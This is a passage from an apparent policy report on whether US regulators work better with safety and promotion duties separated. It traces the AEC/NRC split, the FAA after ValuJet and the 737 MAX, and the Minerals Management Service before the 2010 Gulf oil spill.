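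Supporters of nuclear power had a practical reason to want an independent regulator, because its licences would be easier to defend. Opponents could use the AEC's double role against every licence it issued. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a memorandum advising President Ford on the legislation, names Representative Chet Holifield as the bill's sponsor. Holifield had condemned Strauss's conduct in 1956, but he had also been a sponsor of that year's bill to build six reactors as fast as possible, and had been one of nuclear power's strongest backers in Congress ever since.

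The energy crisis was a second reason to split the AEC. President Nixon proposed in June 1973 to gather federal energy research into one agency, and the Arab oil embargo that October made this urgent. The AEC had most of the research money and laboratories. An agency for all forms of energy could hardly also license one of them, so the regulators had to go elsewhere. A Department of Energy history presents the resulting law as a final version of proposals Nixon had made before resigning in August 1974.

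Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act (*Public Law 93-438*, 1974) on 11 October 1974. It created the NRC, the Energy Research and Development Administration and a council to coordinate energy policy. In the act, Congress declared that separating licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) follows both successors into the early 1980s, when each survived an attempt to dismantle it.

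These motives affect what we can conclude from the split. Congress separated the safety duty because the AEC had lost its credibility, and many who voted to restore that credibility hoped the country would then build more reactors. Congress was not responding to an inquiry that had blamed the dual mandate for an accident, and no serious accident at a commercial reactor had yet harmed the public.

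### Three Mile Island

The worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power happened four years after the NRC opened. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

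President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979 that some of the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of its primary duty of safety. It concluded that the agency could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes.

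This is evidence that removing a promotion duty from the statute does not change the habits of the people who carried it out. Most of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and the NRC had inherited many of the AEC's decisions. The AEC approved construction of the reactor in 1969, and the NRC licensed it to operate in 1978. Four years is also a short time to change an agency when the plants it licenses take about a decade to start operating. The finding is therefore evidence that a split does not work quickly, but it is weaker evidence about whether a split works eventually.

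Other failures that the commission described had no obvious link to promotion. In September 1977, a valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor of similar design. The operators there made the same mistake, but the plant was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer and an NRC inspector both saw the danger, but their warnings never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC had no system for learning from small incidents at the plants it regulated.

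The NRC had also prepared for a different accident, the sudden break of a large pipe. The long fight over emergency cooling had focused attention on such breaks, which engineers could model and turn into numerical limits. The NRC had given less thought to small leaks and to how well operators understood their machines. Biber would expect this even from an agency with only a safety duty, because some safety goals are much harder to measure than others. After the accident, the NRC put far more effort into operator training, control-room design, small equipment failures and emergency planning.

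Reactor safety improved after the AEC was split, but the gains came after the Three Mile Island accident, not directly after the split. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell from several per reactor a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Some of the credit also belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities set up in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, and to owners' discovery that reliable reactors make more money. The AEC might have reformed after the accident even if it had not been split.

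### Davis-Besse and the owner's costs

A later failure, again at Davis-Besse, is a better test of what an agency with only a safety duty does under pressure, because by 2001 few people from the AEC were left at the NRC. Inspectors at another plant had found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

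NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December but never issued it. Instead, they agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date of 16 February. After the plant shut down, workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only the stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back the coolant.

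The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The inspector general added that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a hazard before it would close a plant, although the law required it to act if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. NRC chairman Richard Meserve rejected the finding about costs and defended the staff's judgement as a technical one.

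A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC must ignore an owner's costs when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, but may weigh them when it considers safety measures beyond that. So the complaint at Davis-Besse was that the NRC had considered costs in a decision about adequate protection. In the agency's defence, nobody at the NRC knew about the hole in the lid. The staff were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles, and FirstEnergy later admitted that it had given them false information about the lid's condition.

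The NRC faced this pressure even though the 1974 Act gave it no duty to promote the industry. Its strategic plan at the time listed reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" as one of four performance goals, alongside maintaining safety. Libby had used nearly the same words in 1955. The cost of closing a plant for six weeks was certain and easy to calculate, while the danger of letting it run was a matter of judgement. A regulator can face that imbalance with or without a duty to promote the industry, so separating promotion from safety removes only one of its reasons to give way.

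### The complaint that the NRC stops useful plants

Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that an agency with only a safety duty has reason to ask for one more study each time. Congress and the public will blame the regulator if a reactor it licensed fails, but hardly anyone will notice if a good reactor never gets built. Unbuilt reactors can also lead to deaths, because coal plants used in their place pollute the air, but nobody counts those deaths against the NRC.

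The theory of opposed advocates helps to explain the complaint. Under that theory, a separate judge must sit above the advocates, but the 1974 Act made the NRC both the advocate for safety and the judge. The Department of Energy could argue for new reactors but had no vote on a licence, and no official below the president and Congress had to weigh a plant's benefits against its dangers.

Some evidence supports the complaint. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its first design for NRC review, which then took 42 months. Costs on this scale can keep smaller firms out of the industry. President Trump noted in a May 2025 executive order that only two reactors the NRC had approved for construction since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

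That number is a poor measure of over-caution because it mixes refusals by the regulator with decisions by companies. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites. Utilities finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They abandoned two more in South Carolina partway through construction and never began the rest. NuScale got its approval, but its first project collapsed in 2023 after the expected price of the power rose by about half. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), safety advocates blame the shortage of new plants on cheap natural gas, a lack of finance and other factors outside the NRC's control. The licensing figures fit that explanation well for large reactors. They are weaker evidence about small companies that never applied, or about rules that make a licensed plant more expensive to build.

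Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the agency adopted a mission of protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology through efficient licensing and oversight.

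This is not quite a promotion duty. An agency can avoid unnecessary limits without encouraging anyone to build, just as a driving examiner can pass good drivers without trying to put more cars on the road. But staff may read "enabling" more broadly, and Carrigan's idea of goal ambiguity suggests that some will start to wonder which purpose comes first.

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went much further. It set a policy of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency also had to propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18. Domínguez, Camacho and Allen (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhaul*, expected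 the new rules to follow the White House's capacity goal. Imposing a national target for new reactors on the agency that licenses them gives it a promotion duty in practice, though not by statute.

The deadline for licences may have the larger effect. It is much easier to see whether the NRC decided within 18 months than to judge how careful its review was. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a strong reward for speed will draw effort away from careful review if staff have to trade one for the other. A deadline could also help by cutting requests for information that no reviewer needs. The outcome depends heavily on staffing, and the NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff in the year after Trump took office, according to Camacho.

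### The regulator's independence in late 2026

The 1974 Act separated the NRC's commissioners from the promoters and allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, without citing any of these grounds. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long argued for looser rules and faster licences, resigned that summer. Two people with firsthand knowledge told Camacho that Caputo had hinted she was leaving either in protest or to avoid being fired. A year later the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the heads of such commissions at will. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the bodies likely to come under presidential control (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*,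 2026).

A February 2025 order also gave the White House a say over the NRC's rules. The agency must submit every significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that has long reviewed rules from ordinary departments. If the two can't agree, the president decides. One person familiar with their discussions told Camacho that the aim was to have "no daylight between the White House and the NRC."

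White House review arguably supplies the judge that the 1974 Act left out, an elected official who can weigh energy supply against safety. But the judge in Dewatripont and Tirole's model has to hear a strong case from both sides. The NRC now settles its draft rules with the White House before the public sees them, so outsiders can't easily learn what the safety staff first proposed. Steve Burns, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Camacho that the review had made the NRC's process less transparent.

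White House review has slowed some of the changes the administration wants. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025. The White House received it in July and still had it the following February. A fact sheet from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favours new reactors, put the average review at 70 days. In March 2026 NRC officials said they would finish the overhaul by the deadline of 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). But the agency did not publish its main proposal on reactor licensing and oversight until September. Even if the agency spent no time revising the rule, an average public comment period of 30 days followed by an average White House review would run past the deadline.

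The Department of Energy has regained influence over safety regulation as well. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, sits on a committee that steers the NRC's reforms. In January 2026 the department dropped its long-standing principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to speed up its talks with the NRC about relaxing standards for commercial plants.

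Anonymous officials who object to a policy are not neutral witnesses, and the administration gives a different account. A White House spokesperson told Camacho that regulation had stifled nuclear power for decades and that experienced NRC staff were carrying out the reforms. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, said the agency was "designing the future of nuclear safety regulation" (Nuclear News, *NRC updates*, 2026). Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, thought the administration had begun by treating the NRC as the problem and was learning that it needed a capable regulator.

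The agency has also loosened two of the safeguards that Congress adopted after the Detroit permit. An April 2026 rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, relaxes how it holds the hearings required for new reactors. In November it announced a rule concentrating the safeguards committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). There is a reasonable case for it, since a tenth reactor of a familiar design probably needs less expert attention than the Detroit breeder did. But the committee has already narrowed its work on the rules themselves. In a July letter on the proposed overhaul of reactor regulation, it said that it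 had looked only at the unique, novel and noteworthy aspects of five topics.

A final rule the NRC issued in October 2026 lets the promoter's safety judgements count in licensing. The Department of Energy and the Pentagon may authorise reactors for their own purposes without an NRC licence. A company that later wants to sell the same design commercially can now use that authorisation to help show the NRC that the reactor is safe. In 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that Cohen had spoken at a meeting of the NRC rubber-stamping such designs. Wright said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting said Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review safety at the same time.

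Re-using good test data would save time without weakening safety, and NRC staff may observe the earlier reviews and raise concerns. Burns called that arrangement a "good thing". But the Energy Department is paying for test reactors, approving them and campaigning for more, much as the AEC did in 1956. The NRC is still a separate agency, and its licence is a second check on the department's work. The strength of that check depends on whether commissioners whom the president can dismiss will reject a reactor that the president's Energy Department has approved.

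## The Federal Aviation Administration before and after 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had both promoted aviation and regulated its safety since 1958. After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, Congress rewrote the parts of the law that described those duties but left both with the FAA, whereas it had split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. The FAA's later record is therefore a test of what new wording can achieve without splitting the agency.

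### Two duties in the 1958 act

The U.S. Congress created the agency in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which listed several matters for its administrator to treat as in the public interest. These included regulating air commerce "to best promote its development and safety" and the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". A separate section required the administrator to "encourage and foster" the growth of civil aviation at home and overseas.

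The list did not rank safety above growth. It also included running a common air traffic control system for civil and military aircraft, which is neither promotion nor regulation. That duty would make the FAA a multiple-purpose regulator even if it had never promoted aviation. Of the agency's roughly 45,000 employees, more than 31,000 provide air traffic services and about 8,000 oversee safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025).

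### The ValuJet crash

ValuJet, a low-cost airline, began flying in October 1993 and grew very fast. On 11 May 1996 one of its DC-9s, Flight 592, caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, oxygen generators in the forward cargo hold most probably caused the fire. These canisters produce oxygen through a chemical reaction that makes them very hot. A maintenance contractor had shipped them in cardboard without safety caps, and some were still full although the shipping papers listed them as empty.

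The crash became a dispute about the FAA because officials of the same department publicly contradicted one another. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña and FAA administrator David Hinson insisted that ValuJet was safe. Before the crash, Mary Schiavo, the department's inspector general, had written an article for *Newsweek* saying that she avoided flying on ValuJet because of its many mishaps. Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996) noted that inspectors general traditionally shun this kind of publicity. On 17 June, after a month of intensive inspections, the FAA announced that ValuJet would stop flying.

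Members of Congress wanted to know why the FAA had taken so long to ground ValuJet. The record of a June hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation Safety* (1996), shows that the agency had known of problems at the airline since 1994. In September of that year, an FAA inspector found that one ValuJet aircraft had made 148 flights while unfit to fly. The FAA and the Defense Department produced further critical reports in 1994 and 1995. In February 1996 the FAA warned the airline's president that ValuJet had no structure for handling its rapid growth. That month FAA staff recommended considering an immediate recertification, which would have made the airline prove again that it was fit to operate. At least 13 of the 34 incidents that the FAA cited when it grounded ValuJet had happened before the crash.

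The recertification memo never reached Hinson or his head of regulation, Anthony Broderick, according to Representative James Oberstar. In the Detroit reactor case, the commissioners read the safety warning and went ahead. At the FAA, inspectors found the evidence, but someone below the top officials didn't pass it on. Fear may have played a part. Senator William Cohen's staff had interviewed more than 40 FAA inspectors for an earlier inquiry, and only one would testify, with his identity hidden.

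Officials also did plenty to promote airlines. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* reports that less than three weeks before the crash, Peña praised his department for certifying 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and for having an office that helped applicants through the process. Hinson had run a low-cost airline, Midway. But Peña spoke for the whole Transportation Department, so removing the FAA's promotion duty would not have ended this pressure from above.

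Schiavo offered the most direct evidence that the dual mandate affected a decision. She testified that in the early 1990s the head of the FAA wrote to the secretary asking him to stop her investigations of counterfeit aircraft parts because the agency had to promote aviation. Earlier in the same testimony, however, she said the objection in a letter, apparently the same one, was that the investigations would cost the airlines money. The difference matters because an official can keep worrying about airlines' costs after Congress deletes a promotion duty.

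In its 1997 final report on the accident, the independent National Transportation Safety Board blamed the contractor, ValuJet's supervision of the contractor, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board had recommended better fire protection after a cargo fire on a DC-9 near Nashville in 1988, but the FAA declined to require it, reasoning that the benefits did not justify the expense. Agencies with no promotion duty also weigh safety rules against their cost. Schiavo acknowledged this when she told the House that the White House budget office weighs the cost of every department's safety rules.

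### What Congress changed

The day after ValuJet stopped flying, Peña asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety". Cohen agreed, and wondered why the aviation industry could not do its own promotion. Representative Bud Shuster, who chaired the House committee, called the idea "a red herring", arguing that safety had been the FAA's prime mission for forty years. The 1958 act required airlines to operate with the highest possible degree of safety, but its list of public interests did little to support Shuster's claim.

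Schiavo thought the dual mandate was one cause of the FAA's poor judgement. But more than three months before Congress finished the law, she called deleting the promotional words "a simple word fix" that would do little unless the agency's culture changed.

President Clinton signed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (U.S. Congress, 1996) on 9 October. The table compares the effect of its section titled "Elimination of dual mandate" with the wording in force just before. Congress had reworded that earlier text in 1994 without changing the substance of the 1958 act.

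| Subject | Before October 1996 | After October 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of goals | None | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Aim of regulation | To best promote the development and safety of air commerce | To best promote safety |
| Support for the industry | "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |
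| What the administrator must encourage | The development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | The development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

The title suggests a bigger change than the text makes. Congress removed "promoting" but kept "encouraging and developing", and it added new technology to the things the FAA should encourage. A duty to encourage an industry's development is a promotion duty by any ordinary reading. The heading of the last provision in the table still begins with "Promotion of civil aeronautics". Short accounts, such as Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, report that Congress took out the language about promoting aviation. Congress did remove the word "promoting", but it removed only part of the duty.

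The House had wanted to strike the promotional language from both provisions, but the Senate's milder version of the second prevailed. Negotiators from the two chambers said in their joint report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" but wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety.

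A senator who had helped write the Senate's provisions made a broader claim in the Congressional Record, describing the bill as ending the agency's "dual and dueling missions" and making safety its only mission. The joint report is better evidence of what Congress meant, because negotiators from both chambers agreed on it and it matches the enacted text.

Schiavo was right about the agency's organisation, and Congress had said so in writing. The new ranking of goals is harder to dismiss, because an inspector who wants to ground an airline can now point to a statute that puts safety first. The ranking should also have reduced any goal ambiguity among the staff, but whether it did depends on how the FAA behaved afterwards.

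### The record after 1996

Airline travel became much safer. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, calculated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. After the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009, nearly sixteen years passed before another US airline had a crash that killed dozens of people.

The new wording explains little of this. The FAA began tightening its oversight within weeks of the ValuJet crash, and in July 1996, three months before the law changed, it announced plans to hire 130 more hazardous-materials inspectors and lawyers. In 1998 it required the fire detection and suppression equipment that it had earlier judged too expensive. The crash of TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 led to a White House commission on aviation safety. Airlines also began to share flight data with the agency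 and installed better warning systems in cockpits. The old wording, which ranked growth and safety equally, would not have prevented any of these steps.

A case at Southwest Airlines is more informative because it concerns how FAA staff treated a company. In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that 46 of its aircraft had made nearly 60,000 flights without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them while it caught up on the inspections. Two of the agency's inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA had been calling airlines its "customers" under a policy from 2003, seven years after the 1996 law that made safety its highest priority. Critics at a 2008 House hearing thought this policy had made inspectors reluctant to enforce the rules.

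### Delegation and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX raises the same question about aircraft design. A manufacturer needs FAA approval for each new design, but the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it allows some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. A 2005 rule introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a company to select and manage a unit of them. Boeing's unit started work in 2009. Its members acted for the FAA when they signed a finding, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

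Boeing wrote a plan for each part of the aircraft for showing that the design met the rules. The FAA could then keep the final approval or leave it to Boeing's unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the agency had left 79 of the 87 plans for the MAX to Boeing.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas (2019) reported in *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* that FAA engineers searched their files after the first crash and realised that they did not fully understand MCAS, whose risks the agency had never independently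 assessed.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in 2016. Stumo (2020), whose daughter died in the second crash, told the Senate that the company never informed the FAA of this. According to the inspector general, however, some of the agency's flight-test staff knew, but the people who most needed to assess the change, the key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training, did not.

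In September 2020, after an 18-month inquiry, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that as early as 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, because it had promised Southwest a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737.

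Much like a chief AI officer, these employees had a safety duty and worked for the organisation that wanted the product in use. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39 percent of respondents reported signs of undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But it is rare direct evidence from people with both loyalties, and it suggests that many of them face a real conflict.

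The House inquiry also found pressure inside the FAA. The agency's specialists had concluded that fragments from a failing engine could cut the cables that control the MAX's rudder, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's design anyway. According to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee, about a dozen career engineers and managers shared the concern, and the agency never addressed it. Managers also overruled specialists who objected when Boeing reduced the lightning protection on the 787's wings. In a survey of FAA safety staff, many thought that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

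### Delegation, budgets and the mandate

Delegation is most clearly linked to MCAS. It meant that the people who had the test results worked for a company that would lose money if they spoke up. FAA engineers would not have had that reason for silence, but delegation had left them knowing too little about the system to ask about it. Delegation explains little about the decisions on the rudder cables and the lightning protection, which FAA managers made after the agency's own specialists had done the analysis.

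A shortage of money does not either, although it helps explain why the FAA delegated so much. Daniel Elwell, the acting administrator, told the Senate in 2019 that certifying aircraft without delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The shortage predated the MAX. In July 1996, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996) noted that the FAA had lost $600 million in funding and 5,000 workers over the previous few years, and the committee expected 300 million more passengers by 2002. About 2,500 inspectors were then responsible for every airline in the country.

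Schiavo pointed out that the FAA had carried out almost 5,000 inspections of ValuJet before the crash, so those budget figures are not a full explanation. Cohen said that local inspectors had visited another Florida carrier more than 500 times and missed dangerous violations. He also described an inspector whom the FAA had moved from small planes to large jets without retraining, and who did not know how to open the door. More inspectors would have helped only if the agency had trained them, sent them to the riskiest airlines and acted on what they found.

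The promotion duty is the hardest of the three to isolate. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, two decades after the law put safety first, so the earlier equal ranking of safety and promotion can't be to blame. The law's remaining words about "encouraging and developing" aviation could have influenced the managers who sided with Boeing, but the managers may just have been reluctant to impose large costs on a company late in a project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed the same reluctance at Davis-Besse, although it had no promotion duty.

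Congress pushed in the same direction with a law of October 2018, which required the FAA to set formal objectives for eliminating certification delays and also to oversee delegated work more closely. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) counted parts of the law among Boeing's biggest lobbying successes. The law is evidence for Carrigan's view that an agency's priorities follow those of the politicians above it, regardless of which duty its statute puts first. It did not cause the FAA's approval of the MAX, which came 19 months earlier.

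### Boeing's delegated powers since 2020

After the crashes, Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers but kept the wording of the agency's statutory duties. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assign them advisers from its own staff. The act bars company managers from interfering with these members' work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers must also adopt formal systems for finding and managing hazards, and newly certified aircraft must have modern crew alerts. In 2022 Congress exempted aircraft from the alerting rule if their makers had applied for certification before the act, which included two unfinished versions of the MAX. In return,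 it required two other safety improvements on every MAX.

The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees at Boeing saw the company's safety culture differently, and that some members of its delegated unit still had reason to fear retaliation. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. This was a manufacturing failure, not a design fault. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

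In 2025 the FAA restored some of Boeing's independence. It renewed the company's ODA for three years from June. From late September it also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 jets. Each finished aircraft needs this final approval before delivery. FAA inspectors had issued the certificates for the MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022. Boeing and the FAA now issued them in alternate weeks, which let the agency compare the company's inspections with its own. In October the FAA raised the MAX production cap to 42 a month.

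Two weeks before it announced the return of the certificates, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, the agency said, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off on a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The 2020 ban on interference had not ended the pressure, but this time the FAA learned of it and proposed a penalty.

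The FAA also expected to lose about 1,200 employees in 2025, roughly 3 percent of its staff, through resignation and retirement offers. Inspectors and air traffic controllers were not eligible, but the Congressional Research Service warned that senior leaders and technical experts could still leave. Losing them would matter for delegation because a regulator needs people who understand an aircraft well enough to know which of the manufacturer's findings to check.

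### The commercial space office

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which licenses private rocket launches and re-entries, never lost its promotion duty. It began in 1984 in the office of the transportation secretary and moved to the FAA in 1995, a year before Congress announced the end of the agency's dual mandate. Its statute still requires it to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches by private companies, and also requires its licences to protect public health and safety, property and national security.

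Congress has also limited the office's safety duty to help the industry grow. The office can protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, but until January 2028 the law largely bars it from making rules for the safety of those on board, except in response to a serious accident or a close call. Passengers fly at their own risk after the operator has informed them of the dangers. Congress set this trade-off between growth and safety in the statute, and the officials who issue licences cannot change it.

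In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that promotion had interfered with safety regulation at the FAA's commercial space office. The office's promotional work at the time consisted of activities such as an annual conference and studies of the launch market, which gave it little stake in any particular licence. The GAO warned that conflicts could arise as space tourism developed, and suggested that Congress keep the dual mandate under review. A 2008 study for the Transportation Department found no compelling reason to separate the duties before 2012, and Congress has kept them together.

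A later GAO report, from December 2023, found that the FAA had let launch companies lead nearly all of the investigations into 50 mishaps since 2000 and had never evaluated how well this worked. FAA officials cited a lack of resources. As at Boeing, the company with the most to lose was examining itself, though here too the cause may have been a lack of money rather than a wish to promote the industry.

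Promotion became a much larger part of the office's work in 2025. In August, President Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to increase commercial launches substantially by 2030. The order directed the transportation secretary to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews and to loosen the licensing rules, and created a post in the department for an adviser on innovation and deregulation in commercial space. A target for more launches can conflict with every decision to refuse a licence, which promotional work such as running a conference rarely does.

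Earlier that year, in January, a SpaceX Starship rocket had broken up over the Caribbean, and controllers diverted or held aircraft to avoid the debris. The FAA allowed the next flight before the investigation was complete, and that rocket also broke up, in March. Before the flight after that, the agency nearly doubled the length of the area that aircraft had to avoid, to about 1,600 nautical miles, and required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours for air traffic. It also approved an increase from five to 25 Starship launches a year at the company's Texas site.

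These decisions may show a regulator learning from failures while letting a useful programme continue, or one finding ways to accommodate more launches after each failure. No launch under an FAA licence had killed a member of the public by the end of 2025, so casualties can't distinguish between the two readings. A more useful measure would be how often the office delays a launch against a company's wishes, and whether that changes as the 2030 goal approaches.

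## The Minerals Management Service and the Gulf oil spill of 2010

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil and gas companies, collected what they owed the government and regulated the safety of their drilling. Interior broke up the agency after the Gulf oil spill of 2010, then recombined leasing and safety regulation in July 2026. Carrigan argues that critics blamed the agency's structure for choices that politicians and voters had pushed it to make.

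### How one agency came to hold three duties

Before 1982, two Interior Department agencies shared the offshore work. The Bureau of Land Management chose the areas and sold the leases. The US Geological Survey supervised the companies that held leases and collected royalties, the government's share of what they produced. The Survey was a scientific body and collected royalties poorly. In 1982 the Linowes Commission, an independent panel, reported that the Survey's failures cost the government several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil without reporting it. Dividing the work also led to what the House Appropriations Committee called "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

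James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in January 1982 to take over royalty collection, and gave it offshore leasing and regulation later that year. Its Revenue Management division collected royalties from onshore and offshore leases. Its Offshore Energy division had separate programmes for estimating oil and gas resources, for leasing and environmental studies, and for regulating drilling. The Interior Department kept royalty collection separate from the offshore division so that scientific work would not again take priority over revenue, but it deliberately combined leasing and regulation to end disputes over jurisdiction.

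MMS therefore had two possible conflicts. Offshore Energy had a dual mandate because leasing the seabed for development is a promotion duty. Collecting royalties does not count as promotion, but it gave the agency a stake in production.

### The standard account of the spill

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped from the well. Many critics concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had been lax because strict regulation would have reduced both leasing and revenue. In *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, the law professor Honigsberg (2011) traces the spill to Watt's reorganisation and argues that a disaster was only a matter of time afterwards. Honigsberg notes that MMS collected more than $210 billion between 1983 and 2010. From 1998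 it often drew 40 to 50 percent of its discretionary budget from its own receipts.

There was plenty of evidence that MMS was lax. It had 60 inspectors for 3,795 production platforms in the Gulf. It developed safety standards with the industry and left some voluntary, including one on safety management that Interior made mandatory only after the spill. Staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals and hunting trips from companies they oversaw, though this had stopped by 2007. Some current and former MMS scientists told reporters anonymously that managers routinely overruled them when they found environmental risks.

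Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up on 19 May 2010. He said that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" that Interior had to divide for the sake of enforcement, energy development and revenue collection alike. Three bodies replaced it:

- The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collects royalties.
- The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sells leases and reviews their environmental effects.
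- The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) writes safety rules, inspects rigs and reviews applications for drilling permits.

BSEE's role in permits gave the safety bureau a chance to stop a well before drilling began. The revenue office opened in October 2010 because Interior could move that division almost intact. Separating leasing from safety took a year longer because their work was, as Interior told Congress, "tightly interconnected".

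### The revenue conflict

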